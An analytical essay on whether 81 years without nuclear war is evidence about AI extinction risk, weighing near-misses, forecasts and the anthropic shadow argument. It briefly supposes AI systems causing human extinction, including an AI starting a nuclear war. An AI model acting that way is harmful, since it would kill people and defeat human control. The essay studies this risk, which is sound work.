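# Surviving the nuclear age as evidence about the risk of extinction from AI

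## The nuclear record since 1945 and the question it raises about AI

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since then, although nine now have them. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), an article on nuclear strategy, recounts that many people at the start of the nuclear age feared that without a ban or international control, the world would soon fall into nuclear war.

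Some researchers now fear that AI systems more capable than people could cause human extinction. Others reply that people also expected the worst in the nuclear age, and it did not happen. This reply has three steps.

1. Nobody has fought a nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945.
2. So nuclear war was less likely than people feared, or humanity manages dangerous technology well.
3. So AI is less likely to destroy humanity than the warnings suggest.

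Each step in this argument can fail separately. The 81 years of survival may be poor evidence, because only people whose world survived are around to count them (a problem philosophers call anthropic shadow). Even if they are good evidence, they may reflect mostly luck and little skill. And even if nuclear war was unlikely, the reason may have no counterpart in AI, such as mutual deterrence, where each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return.

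### How a quiet record counts as evidence

The standard way to weigh such a record is Bayesian updating, which starts from the likelihood of the evidence, or how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a safer one in which the chance of nuclear war is 0.1% a year and a more dangerous one in which it is 2% a year. The chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war is then about 92% (0.999 to the power of 81) on the safer hypothesis and about 19% (0.98 to the power of 81) on the more dangerous one. The record is nearly five times as probable on the safer hypothesis, so someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible should now give the safer one a probability of about 83%.

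The record is some evidence about the risk, but it is much weaker evidence for choosing between two low figures. A yearly chance of 0.5% would still have produced 81 quiet years about two times in three, so the record barely helps distinguish it from a yearly chance of 0.1%.

This calculation treats every year without a nuclear war the same. Hellman, a cryptographer who has written widely on nuclear risk, compares the years since 1945 to tosses of a weighted coin, where heads means nuclear war. If the coin drops straight onto tails every time, it is probably weighted heavily towards tails. If it sometimes teeters on its edge first, it is probably weighted less heavily, even if it has never landed heads. The teetering tosses represent near-misses, events said to have come close to causing nuclear war. How reassuring the 81 years are therefore depends partly on how close the near-misses came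 to war, and historians disagree about that even in the two most famous cases.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis and the submarine B-59

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and on 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island. The two governments reached a settlement within a week. Hellman reports that Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk of nuclear escalation at up to about one in 100. The historian Sergey Radchenko, writing in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), thinks it is impossible to put a number on something that did not happen.

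Kennedy's figure rested on incomplete information. In *Closer now than ever* (2024), an interview with Meduza, Radchenko points out that the Americans did not know the Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which the troops might have used against an invasion. Nor did they know how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, felt about nuclear war. When Fidel Castro raised the idea of a nuclear strike, Khrushchev was horrified and talked about it for days. The presence of the weapons suggests the crisis was more dangerous than Kennedy thought, while Khrushchev's reaction suggests it was less so. Radchenko's own accounts differ, though, on whether the local commander ever had authority to use the weapons. In the interview, he says Khrushchev withdrew that authority as soon as he learned that Kennedy was about to speak. In the Engelsberg Ideas essay, he thinks the commander probably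 never had it, since the evidence for it is a draft order that nobody signed or sent.

The best-known near-miss of the Cuban missile crisis involved the Soviet submarine B-59. It was one of four diesel submarines that had left port on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo, and on 27 October American ships and aircraft were pursuing it. In the popular story, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, stopped him. The story became famous at a 2002 conference in Havana, where Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, told the press that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", a quote printed in the *Lawrence Journal-World*.

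Much of this comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, the submarine is still under water and depth charges have been exploding beside the hull. The air is at 45 to 50 °C and high in carbon dioxide, men are fainting, and Savitsky cannot reach the General Staff. He orders the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that "maybe the war has already started up there". He then controls his temper, consults Arkhipov and the political officer, and decides to surface.

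Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different account in 2012, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarises. In his version, B-59 had already surfaced at night to charge its batteries when American planes flew low over it, shining searchlights and firing guns. Savitsky, convinced that war had begun, called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

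Neither version contains the three-man vote, found in many retellings, in which Arkhipov alone refused. Neither man saw what happened on the conning tower, but Arkhipov did, and he spoke about it in public once, in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he describes the searchlights that blinded the captain and more than 300 shells fired past the boat, and he grants that a captain might have dived on instinct and taken the shooting for war. He leaves out the nuclear torpedo and his own part. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59, and Radchenko told Meduza that he found nothing about it in the files that the Russian defence ministry released in 2022. He added that this proves nothing in itself. The lack of a record is even weaker evidence because, according to the archive, the commanders tried to suppress the story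 for almost 40 years.

Historians disagree about whether luck prevented nuclear war in 1962. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, holds that sheer luck, more than anything else, saved the world. Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compared nine published accounts of the B-59 encounter and found many contradictions. He concluded that no participant deserves to be called the man who saved the world and that good luck does not explain the peaceful ending. Radchenko is also sceptical, and quotes another historian's view that the chance of a nuclear war arising from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". On the crisis as a whole, however, Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, traces a shift from early accounts of brilliant crisis management, several of them by Kennedy's own circle, to a picture of a dangerous draw that owed something to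 luck.

The sceptics have good reason to distrust the details. But Orlov and Ketov, who disagree about where and when the incident happened, both describe a captain who thought war might have begun and called for a nuclear weapon. Little in the hardware would have stopped him. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Pavel Podvig (2025) explains that the Soviet navy gave crews at sea custody of nuclear torpedoes, and that Soviet weapons of the period had no devices to block unauthorised use. Even if he had fired the torpedo at a warship, nuclear war would have followed only if Kennedy had answered with nuclear weapons and Khrushchev, who thought such a war suicidal, had replied in kind.

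### Petrov's false alarm

In the first hour of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received signals from the Soviet early-warning satellites. It was a bad time for an alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) recall in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the United States was openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was preparing a military exercise.

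The satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Petrov judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage, not just five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. He was right. According to Russia Matters, a satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds as missile launches.

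Some people say that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. Radchenko told the story that way to Meduza, while calling the evidence a little unreliable. In Podvig's account, Petrov reported to the higher command centre that the alarm was false. The difference matters because the first version makes Petrov the only safeguard against a launch caused by a computer error, while the Soviet procedure that Podvig reconstructs had considerably more safeguards.

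An alarm had to pass through, or at least be assessed by, the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces before the General Staff acted on it. If the General Staff accepted it, the duty officer would set up a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself order a launch. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In September 1983 there would have been no such explosions. Even after an explosion, the leaders could choose not to respond, and they might have treated a single detonation as an accident.

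According to a 2022 blog post from the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which Podvig runs, Petrov made a brave and correct call but did not avert a nuclear war, because someone higher up would certainly have recognised the alarm as false and, at worst, the leadership would have issued the preliminary command.

This is the most detailed case against any famous near-miss, but its sources are limited. Podvig writes that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents exist, so most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He also grants that the system technically allowed a launch on early-warning data alone, though he thinks the Soviet leadership would have considered that extremely risky. Even according to the 2022 post, nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack. The chance of war that night was probably much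 smaller than the legend implies, but nobody has shown that it was negligible.

### The longer list

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases of near nuclear use. Besides the Cuban missile crisis and Petrov's alarm, they include an exercise tape that American air defence mistook for a real attack in 1979, a faulty computer chip that caused another American alert in 1980, NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, a research rocket that Russia misidentified in 1995, and the India–Pakistan crises of 1999 and 2001–02. The report concludes that the world has been lucky and that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by breaching protocol.

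Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *On the brink*, reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and reached the opposite conclusion, that with rare exceptions the people in charge were careful and that none of the incidents was a truly close call. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962. Benoît Pelopidas, one of the Chatham House authors, considers such confidence dangerous in itself. His article *The unbearable lightness of luck* examines why people overestimate their control over nuclear crises, and Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, complains that political and military leaders have long acknowledged nuclear luck while scholars have ignored it.

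Any such list is also incomplete. Lewis and colleagues warn that outsiders know little about incidents in China or North Korea, and that the lack of known cases there should not reassure anyone. Podvig is more confident about the Soviet Union and thinks its most serious incidents have now come to light. Still, a list made in 1990 would have left out the B-59 incident.

### Whether a nuclear war would have killed everyone

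Humanity might well have survived a nuclear war. Blast, burns and fallout from a full exchange between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people, and famine could kill many more. Burning cities would send up soot. If enough of it reached the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, it could dim the sun and ruin harvests for years, an effect called nuclear winter.

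In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled how nuclear war would affect food supplies. They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Other modellers think the soot from burning cities would cause much less cooling. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated an India–Pakistan war and found that most of the soot would stay too low in the atmosphere to linger. Estimates range from hundreds of millions of deaths to most of humanity, and much of the gap comes from disagreement about how cities burn. Even in the famine study's worst case, well over a billion people would survive.

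Toby Ord, the philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate such risks, said in 2024 that there is no known scientific pathway by which nuclear war with current arsenals could lead to extinction. In a 2025 report on extinction risk from AI, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, similarly thought it very unlikely that an AI could kill everyone by starting a nuclear war, because people are too numerous and too widely spread.

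Ord's statement is about today's arsenals, which total about 12,000 warheads, whereas the world had around 70,000 in the mid-1980s, soon after Petrov's alarm. Also, his own estimates are of existential risk, which includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recovered.

The difference between nuclear war and extinction matters for the argument about AI, because the absence of nuclear war since 1945 distinguishes the two hypotheses far better than human survival does. The hypotheses put the yearly chance of nuclear war at 0.1% and 2%. If any such war had a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had a 99.9% chance of surviving the 81 years on the safer hypothesis and more than a 98% chance on the dangerous one. These likelihoods are almost equal, so human survival alone is almost no evidence about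 which hypothesis is true.

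## Two readings of the record: competence or luck

People who accept the same nuclear history draw opposite conclusions from it. In *How good is humanity at coordination?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) describes two camps. One points to reckless behavior that led to near-misses, and concludes that humans probably can't handle extremely dangerous technology. The other replies that since 1945 no country has used a nuclear weapon and none has gone off by accident, which suggests that humanity handles such technology well. The two camps also tend to give very different estimates of the risk from AI. Shlegeris leans towards the first camp and wrote most of his post as a dialogue with the second. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, mostly agreed with the second camp and defended it in the comments.

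### The case for competence

Shah argues that nuclear weapons and state bioweapons programmes have given people many chances to cause an enormous disaster by accident, yet no such accident has killed a significant fraction of humanity. Shah concludes that some filter probably stops the worst failures, even if nobody can say what it is. Shlegeris replies that accidental releases from bioweapons programmes have already killed thousands of people, and he sees no particular reason why they couldn't do worse. Shah answers that there may well be a reason that people haven't found. Similarly, a passenger who has often landed safely in fog can infer that something guides the plane without having heard of radar.

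Shah also says he would think the filter much weaker if COVID-19 turned out to have come from a failure of biosecurity. He applies the argument mainly to accidents, because almost everyone wants to prevent an accident, while some people may want a conflict. He considers the Second World War, which he says killed about 2% of humanity, the strongest example against him. His focus on accidents leaves part of the nuclear record outside his argument. Petrov's false alarm was an accident in this sense, but the Cuban missile crisis was a conflict in which accidents could also have happened.

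The optimist in the dialogue also distrusts the stories of near-misses. Many of Shlegeris's examples come from *The Doomsday Machine* by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom the optimist considers an unreliable activist. Shah had no opinion on Ellsberg but agreed that such stories are probably sensationalised. Retellings of the B-59 incident give this suspicion some support, since many include a dramatic three-man vote that neither witness described.

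Even if Shah is right about the filter, it may not be competence. It could be fear of retaliation, or a selection effect, as another commenter, Vaniver, pointed out.

### The case for luck

Shlegeris thinks how governments have handled nuclear weapons is better evidence than the fact that humanity has survived. His main example is the "dead hand", a Soviet system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The best argument for his approach is that survival is a single observation, while governments have made thousands of decisions about how to build, guard and threaten to use nuclear weapons. Vaniver compares the problem to judging a poker player who won last week. The player may be skilled or may just have had good cards, and watching how they play would help to tell which.

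The physicist Max Tegmark judges humanity's conduct even more harshly. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), he compares the world's arsenals to a single device with two knobs, one for its explosive power and one for the chance that it goes off in any given year. He calls humanity's record of reducing such risks "inexcusably pathetic".

Conduct can be hard to interpret, though. One commenter on Shlegeris's post noted that under deterrence, states benefit from looking ready to fire at any moment, even when they don't want to fire. The dead hand may even have reduced the risk of a launch on a false alarm, because leaders who are sure they can retaliate after an attack have less reason to act on a warning that could be wrong. Some of what looks reckless may therefore have made war less likely, and outsiders can't easily tell which parts did.

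### Which bets from 1945 should count

The optimist in the dialogue proposes a test, which is to imagine that both sides had bet in 1945 on questions with clear answers, such as how many nuclear weapons countries would fire in war over the next fifty years and how many people those weapons would kill. The answer to both was zero, so the pessimists would have lost.

Shlegeris concedes that bet but wants to count others, such as whether anyone would build a doomsday machine and whether countries would take particular precautions against accidental war. He thinks he would have won almost all of those. He might have given peace a 30% chance, and it isn't very embarrassing when a 30% event happens. He suspects the optimists would have given 5% to several reckless acts that he would have given 30%, which is a worse mistake.

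A simple way to score such bets is to compare the probabilities that the two sides gave to what happened. Suppose the optimist had given peace 90%. Peace then favours the optimist by three to one (90% against 30%), while each reckless act favours Shlegeris by six to one (30% against 5%). On these numbers, one reckless act is enough to put him ahead.

The optimist replies that Shlegeris overstates the chance he would have given peace, because writers of the time, such as Bertrand Russell, seem to have given it a very small one. Shlegeris accepts this. If he would have given peace only 5%, the fact that it lasted favours the optimist by 18 to one, and he would need two independent reckless acts to outweigh that.

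A more basic problem with this scoring is that the bets test different claims. A bet on a doomsday machine tests whether states behave recklessly, while a bet on war tests whether their recklessness leads to war. Someone who expected plenty of recklessness and no war would have won both. The bets on conduct support a high estimate of the danger only if someone can show how much each reckless act raised the chance of war.

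David Manheim, another commenter, doubts that Shlegeris would have won the conduct bets so easily. Countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the SALT agreements on arms limits, and accepted international inspections. South Africa, Libya and several former Soviet republics gave up their nuclear weapons or programmes. Someone who bet every year against any such step would have won in many years but not all. Manheim adds that it is hard to judge odds fairly after the fact.

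The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, makes a similar point in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. He says that past states of ignorance are hard to recapture, and recalls how worried American liberals were in 1984 that the Reagan administration would push the conflict with the Soviet Union into a nuclear confrontation.

Some people did record probabilities in advance. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists several such surveys. In 2005, the Lugar Survey asked 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and their median answer was 20%. No attack came. That result favours a forecast of 1% over the specialists' 20%, but only by 99 to 80, so even a clear outcome provides little evidence about which forecast was better when it covers a single decade.

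### What 81 quiet years imply

The following calculations are illustrative and assume at first that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year. At 1% a year, the probability of 81 years without a nuclear war is 0.44, so avoiding one would have taken about as much luck as winning a coin toss. At 5% a year, the probability is 0.016. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly chance as high as 5%, but it fits 1% well.

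Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that an event will happen next year as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), if it has happened in *s* of the past *n* years. With no nuclear wars in 81 years, that is 1/83, or about 1.2%. The same model puts the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 50 years at about 38%. A fixed yearly chance of 1.2% would give about 45%, but under Laplace's rule each further year without nuclear war lowers the estimate for later years.

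The rule starts by treating every yearly chance of war from 0 to 100% as equally likely. That implies a 50% chance of war in the first year, which few people would have accepted even in 1945. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about a 0.6% chance for next year, half the rule's estimate.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, two contributors who sign as Peter and Josh describe a related difficulty, which is that estimates that start from ignorance depend on how the possible outcomes are listed. Someone who lists many kinds of containment and one kind of large war as the outcomes of a crisis, and then treats them all as equally likely, will conclude that large war is improbable.

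The estimate from Laplace's rule also doesn't depend on the kind of event. Since 1945 there has been no nuclear strike in war and no nuclear war that killed ten million people. The rule gives both events the same 1.2% probability, although the second is plainly less likely.

When an expected death toll comes mostly from a rare and enormous disaster, the actual toll will usually be far lower, so a low toll doesn't by itself show that humanity was lucky. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host, Spencer Greenberg, infers from such a gap that the world was incredibly lucky. He takes 300 million deaths as a low estimate for a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. If one near-miss had even a 5% chance of leading to that war, the expected number of deaths was 15 million, while nuclear weapons have killed fewer than a million people. But with a 5% chance of war, 95 out of 100 such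 near-misses would end without one.

### What the near-misses add

Near-misses seem to offer more information than the number of years without a nuclear war. In a 2021 interview with Toby Ord on the podcast Rationally Speaking, the host, Julia Galef, said she would have put the chance of nuclear war at perhaps 25% in many of them, including the Cuban missile crisis. Those estimates make it very surprising that no war happened. With ten independent near-misses, each with a 25% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be about one in 18. Galef took this as a reason to doubt her ability to judge such events.

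Ord agreed that estimates that add up to such large numbers are probably wrong. He said it is extremely difficult to assign probabilities to past events when the outcome is known, and that very little has been written about how to do it.

Galef's doubt is sound. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the ten near-misses each had a 25% or a 1% chance of leading to war. After ten safe outcomes, they should be about 94% confident in the lower figure. But an individual near-miss could still have been dangerous. If one had a 50% chance of war and the other nine had a 1% chance each, there would still be about a 46% chance of avoiding war in all ten. The record is compatible with Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war over Cuba was between one in three and even, provided there were few other crises like it.

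One can also estimate the danger of near-misses from the record itself. If none of *k* near-misses led to war, then under Laplace's rule the next one has a 1/(*k* + 2) chance of doing so. Multiplying this by the number of near-misses per year gives a yearly chance of war.

| Near-misses in 81 years | Chance that the next one leads to war | Implied chance of war per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
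| 20 | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 1.2% |

According to the Future of Life Institute, Seth Baum and Robert de Neufville of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute examined 60 historical incidents that could have escalated to nuclear war, so 60 is a realistic length for such a list. Using 60 incidents instead of 10 hardly changes the estimate. With more near-misses there were more occasions for war, but since none of them led to war, each was probably less dangerous, and the two effects almost cancel out.

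The length of the list matters much more if someone knows independently how dangerous each case was, for instance from who could have launched which weapons. If each near-miss had a 5% chance of leading to war, ten of them would imply a yearly chance of about 0.6% and twenty about 1.2%. The 5% would have to come from historians, who disagree too much about the individual cases to supply it.

### Testing the assumptions

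The figure of 0.056 depends on the near-misses being independent, and they may not be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that leaders are so cautious that no near-miss will ever lead to war, and a 50% chance that they are so careless that each near-miss has a 50% chance of leading to war. Before anything has happened, the chance of war in any one near-miss is 25%, as in Galef's calculation. But the probability of getting through all ten is now about 0.5, and anyone who sees that happen should be almost certain that the leaders are cautious. This is a numerical version of Shah's filter, and it explains the record without requiring much luck.

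Near-misses can also come in clusters. Petrov's false alarm and NATO's Able Archer exercise both took place in the autumn of 1983, when relations between the superpowers were very bad. Treating them as two separate tests may count one dangerous period twice.

A constant yearly chance is another convenient assumption. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), a statistical study of wars from 1816 to 2007, assumes one for war in general because the rate at which wars break out looks fairly steady. There is no such series for checking the assumption for nuclear war. If Gavin is right that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962, the danger fell sharply. As an illustration, a yearly chance of 3% for the first 17 years and 0.5% for the next 64 gives a probability of 0.43 for the whole quiet record, almost the same as a steady 1%. The record fits both histories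 about equally well, but the steady 1% implies twice as much danger next year.

The danger may also be rising. The physicist David Gross puts the yearly chance of nuclear war at about 2%, twice what it was at the end of the twentieth century, according to a statement from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026). He points to the collapse of arms control treaties and argues that mutual deterrence, which worked imperfectly between two superpowers, has no stable outcome among three or more. At the same event, the chemist W. E. Moerner said there has been no nuclear war so far because "Cooler heads prevailed", but warned that there now seem to be too few of them. Moerner accepts the competence reading but isn't reassured by it, because the competence belonged to particular people.

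Gross also says that civilisation has a half-life of 34 years, the time it takes for the chance of avoiding nuclear war to fall to 50% if the risk of war is 2% a year. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* presents a similar remark by him as a 50% chance that humans will be extinct in a little over three decades. That would follow only if any nuclear war killed everyone.

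The hardest assumption to test concerns what a near-miss shows about safeguards. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two competing theories of accidents. According to high reliability theory, organisations that put safety first, build in backups and learn from their mistakes can run hazardous technology almost without accidents. According to normal accident theory, serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems that are complex, so that their parts interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, applies the second theory to nuclear alert and launch systems, drawing on experience with spaceflight, deep-water drilling and chemical plants.

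The safety record of American nuclear weapons seemed to favour high reliability theory until Sagan went through formerly classified archives. He found that nuclear-armed bombers had strayed into the Soviet warning net and that Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. In his view, individual common sense, factors outside the organisation and luck did more than the system to prevent war in such cases.

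Sagan's evidence shows that the safeguards were worse than officials believed. It doesn't show how close any incident came to war, because that depends on how many safeguards were left. In Podvig's reconstruction of the 1983 false alarm, several safeguards remained after Petrov. In Ketov's account of B-59, a signalling officer accidentally delayed the captain by getting stuck in a stairway. The false alarm is some evidence of competence and B-59 is evidence of luck, but a simple count of incidents treats them as equal.

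### What experts and forecasters expect

Specialists and forecasters have already weighed much of this evidence. In the 2024 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%. The median was 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among a sample of 401 members of the public.

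The table compares these answers with some others. The yearly figures are approximate, and the events differ a great deal in severity.

| Forecasters | Event | Estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 specialists, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
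| Experts, 2024 | More than ten million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| David Gross, 2026 | Nuclear war | | 2% |

The superforecasters' two answers are hard to reconcile. In 2022 they gave a 1.8% chance to an event that would kill around 800 million people, and in 2024 they gave a 1% chance to one that would kill at least ten million. The groups and end dates differed, but the much less severe event should still have been more likely.

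Most of these estimates are well below the 1.2% a year from Laplace's rule, partly because they concern larger wars. But they can't settle the argument between Shlegeris and Shah, because the forecasters relied on the same record. In the 2024 study, participants who gave low estimates cited the absence of nuclear use since 1945, along with deterrence, rational leaders and better safety mechanisms. Those who gave high estimates cited current conflicts, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control.

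The participants disagreed about what a real accident would mean. Williams and colleagues asked them how an accidental nuclear detonation before 2030 would change their forecasts. The median expert and the median superforecaster would not have changed theirs, but roughly 15% would have lowered their estimated probability of a catastrophe because the accident could serve as a wake-up call.

The more recent *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) found much wider disagreement. In three workshops, 36 experts and forecasters considered imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of escalation at each step, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis involving China, their estimates of the chance of that final outcome differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the average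 wait for an all-out nuclear war would be eleven seconds by one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Part of the spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Giving each of five steps a 10% chance yields one in 100,000, while giving each step 1% yields one in ten billion. But the participants also disagreed about which steps a war would follow, and their field of expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was. Kwong and colleagues note that forecasters normally improve by checking their estimates against results, and that nuclear history has produced far too few uses and near-misses for this.

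## Whether the evidence is weaker because only survivors can look back

The calculations so far treat 81 years without a nuclear war like 81 coin tosses that all came up safe. But survivors always look back on years without extinction, however dangerous those years were, so some people conclude that survival can't show that the danger was small. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, a limit on what people can observe because they must exist to observe it.

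### The anthropic shadow

The best-known version of the argument is about natural disasters. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) considers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars. It argues that estimating their likelihood from how often they happened in the past systematically underestimates the risk of any catastrophe that destroys observers. The term "anthropic shadow" refers both to past catastrophes that nobody could observe, because they would have left no observers, and to the bias in risk estimates that supposedly follows.

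In their model, *P* is the chance of a catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, in a given period, and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives one. Their example sets *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1. If 1,000 inhabited planets all faced these odds, 500 would have an eruption in one period, and everyone would die on 450 of those. That would leave 550 inhabited planets, 50 of them with an eruption in their past. The survivors would find eruptions on one planet in 11, but the true chance was one in two, or 5.5 times as high.

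In general, a planet escapes an eruption with probability 1 − *P*, and has one but survives it with probability *PQ*. Among survivors, the share that have had an eruption is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). Dividing the true chance *P* by this share gives an overconfidence factor of (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*. This factor grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If nobody could survive one, survivors would find no catastrophes in their past, whatever *P* was.

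In the comments on *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Rafael Harth applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons. Harth thinks countries probably used them in most branches of the multiverse, and people don't find themselves in those branches because far fewer people live there. If so, Galef's estimate of a 25% chance of war in each of many near-misses could be right even though survivors see no nuclear war in their past. This explanation requires that the other branches exist and that nuclear war greatly reduces the number of people in them, though Harth is unsure whether it does reduce the number that much.

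### Survival as evidence of safety

Stuart Armstrong begins *Anthropics made easy?* by asking whether humanity's survival of the Cold War is evidence that the Cold War was less dangerous. The answer is yes, but five of the seven people Armstrong had asked got it wrong.

Armstrong traces the mistake to a true statement, that anyone discussing the question must have survived, no matter how dangerous the Cold War was. Given the discussion, the probability of survival is 1 either way. But the question is how probable a safe Cold War is, given survival, and Bayes' theorem answers that:

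P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) / P(survival)

Survival is more probable if the Cold War was safe than if it was dangerous, so learning that humanity survived raises the probability that the Cold War was safe. Armstrong later marked the broader theory of anthropic reasoning in the rest of the post as obsolete, but not this argument.

A version of Russian roulette shows why survivors should treat their survival as evidence. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. By Bayes' theorem, the player should now be 99.9% sure of holding the safer gun. Someone who thinks survivors learn nothing would have no reason to keep that gun for a second round and might as well switch. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both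 about one time in 1,000, because they always face the dangerous gun once. An outside observer would therefore bet on the players who keep their gun.

### Why the two effects cancel

The most detailed reply to Ćirković and colleagues is *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024). Thomas accepts that survivors' records understate a given rate of catastrophe. Someone who knew that *P* was one in two should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in 11. But a historian doesn't know *P* and has to infer it from the record. Long survival is itself evidence that *P* is low, and Thomas shows that this exactly cancels the bias in the record.

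Suppose people have survived 11 periods, one of which had an eruption, and they had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. They want to know whether *P*, the chance of an eruption in each period, is one in two or one in 11. Given that they survived, a record of exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as probable if *P* is one in two. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues point to. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as probable if *P* is one in 11. Combining the two ratios favours the lower figure by about 72 to one. The same record would favour it by exactly as much on a planet where eruptions never killed anyone.

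The two effects cancel because *P* affects how many eruptions happen, but not how likely each one is to be deadly. Thomas compares this to tossing a coin of unknown bias beside a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. If you already know how many heads came up, you learn nothing more about the coin's bias from the dog's silence.

The remaining objection is that people on Earth, unlike the person tossing the coin, could not have seen the other result. Thomas answers it with two imaginary people. Jack is an Earthling whose ancestors survived every eruption. Jill is a Martian who studies Earth's history from a planet with no risk of extinction. Jill could have found everyone on Earth dead, so their survival gives her evidence about the eruption rate. Jack can know everything Jill knows about that history, including that they both exist. The only relevant difference is that he knows he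 is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which is no more probable at one eruption rate than at another. Thomas concludes that they should reach the same estimate of the rate.

Thomas makes a similar criticism of a 2019 calculation by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, a record about a million times more likely if the yearly chance of natural extinction is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. The three worried that humans may have needed much of that time to become able to study their own past, in which case anyone who studied it would find a long record. In the extreme case where humans needed all of it, the record supports every rate equally under the corrected calculation. But the correction assumes that humans lasted long enough to become observers, and their lasting that long is itself strong evidence of a low rate.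 When Thomas includes that evidence, he gets the original estimate again.

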